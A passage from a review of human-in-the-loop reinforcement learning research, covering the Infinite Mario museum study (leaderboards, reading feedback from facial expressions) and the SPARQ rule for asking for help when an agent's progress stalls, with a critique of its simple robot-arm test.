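The Infinite Mario study had far more participants than CREW or GUIDE. Li and colleagues ran it at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 took part, usually alongside family or friends. They kept the data of 498, excluding people who had misunderstood the instructions, pressed keys at random or had other problems.

The visitors' feedback increased at first and then fell sharply, and their agents' scores also rose and then fell. The scores fell partly because many visitors, once Mario could run to the end of a level, started to teach him something harder that earned no points, such as picking up mushrooms. To do this, they had to make him stop running to the right. A falling score can therefore mean that the trainer has changed the goal rather than lost interest. A simulated trainer based on the task reward would not change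 the goal.

To see whether competition helps, the researchers showed some visitors a leaderboard with the scores of the others in their group. Agents trained with the leaderboard performed significantly better, especially among the best trainers, although the visitors who saw it didn't give significantly more feedback. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier attempt to hold people's attention, in which the agent was designed to behave worse whenever feedback became rarer. People responded with more feedback, but the agent performed worse.

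### Reading feedback from faces

Trainers might not need to press keys if a computer could read approval from their faces. Li and colleagues filmed the visitors and told some of them that their expressions would help train the agent. Only the key presses actually trained it, because reading faces reliably in real time was too difficult.

They later trained a neural network to classify a key press as positive or negative from a two-second clip of a face, centred on the press. They tested it on people whose clips were not in the training data.

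| What visitors had | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither instructions about faces nor a leaderboard | 66% | 50% |
| Instructions to use their faces | 70% | 51% |
| A leaderboard | 73% | 50% |
| Both | 78% | 51% |

The first row matters most for a trainer who wants to save effort, because people exaggerated their expressions when they thought the agent was watching, and performing an expression takes effort.

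The researchers then replayed the recorded training sessions, replacing each key press with the network's guess. In the first three groups, the agents did only a little better than with random feedback. In the fourth, they scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 when they learned from the real presses, counted only as positive or negative. Both scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100 points.

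This test was easier than live use would be, because the key presses marked which moments to analyze. Without them, a system would also have to distinguish reactions to the agent from unrelated expressions, such as a museum visitor smiling at her brother. The test was harder in one respect, because the people in the recordings were reacting to a different agent from the one being trained.

### Asking only when progress stalls

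A trainer could also save effort if the agent asked for help only when it needed it. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) proposes a rule for this, called SPARQ. The agent tracks a measure of its progress, such as its average score or its distance from the goal, and asks for help if this measure gets clearly worse or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It must wait after each request and can make only a fixed number of requests. The takeover study found that people tend to do something similar unprompted, stepping in after a lack of progress.

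In the experiment, a program acted as the trainer, and a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube. Each agent learned for 50,000 steps.

| When the agent asks | Success | Share of budget used | Requests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ and random asking both needed half as many requests as asking at every step, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the timing of requests mattered. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H do report, though, that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking. They attribute the close result to the simplicity of the task, in which many moments are equally good for asking.

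The task was very simple. The agent received the cube's position and had to output a position for the arm, so it could succeed by learning to copy its input. The agent that asked at every step made only 1.33 requests per success, so most attempts probably lasted one or two steps. A better test would use a long task in which random requests often come at useless moments.

It would also need people, because the researchers suggest that SPARQ's steady rate of requests would tire a person less than sudden bursts, and a program can't get tired. Someone who has to stay available for occasional questions may find this as draining as watching continuously, or may need time to work out what the agent is doing before answering. SPARQ also needs a measure of progress, here the distance to the cube, to decide when to ask. The agent would have no such measure for a task that only a person can judge, such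 as building a beautiful waterfall.
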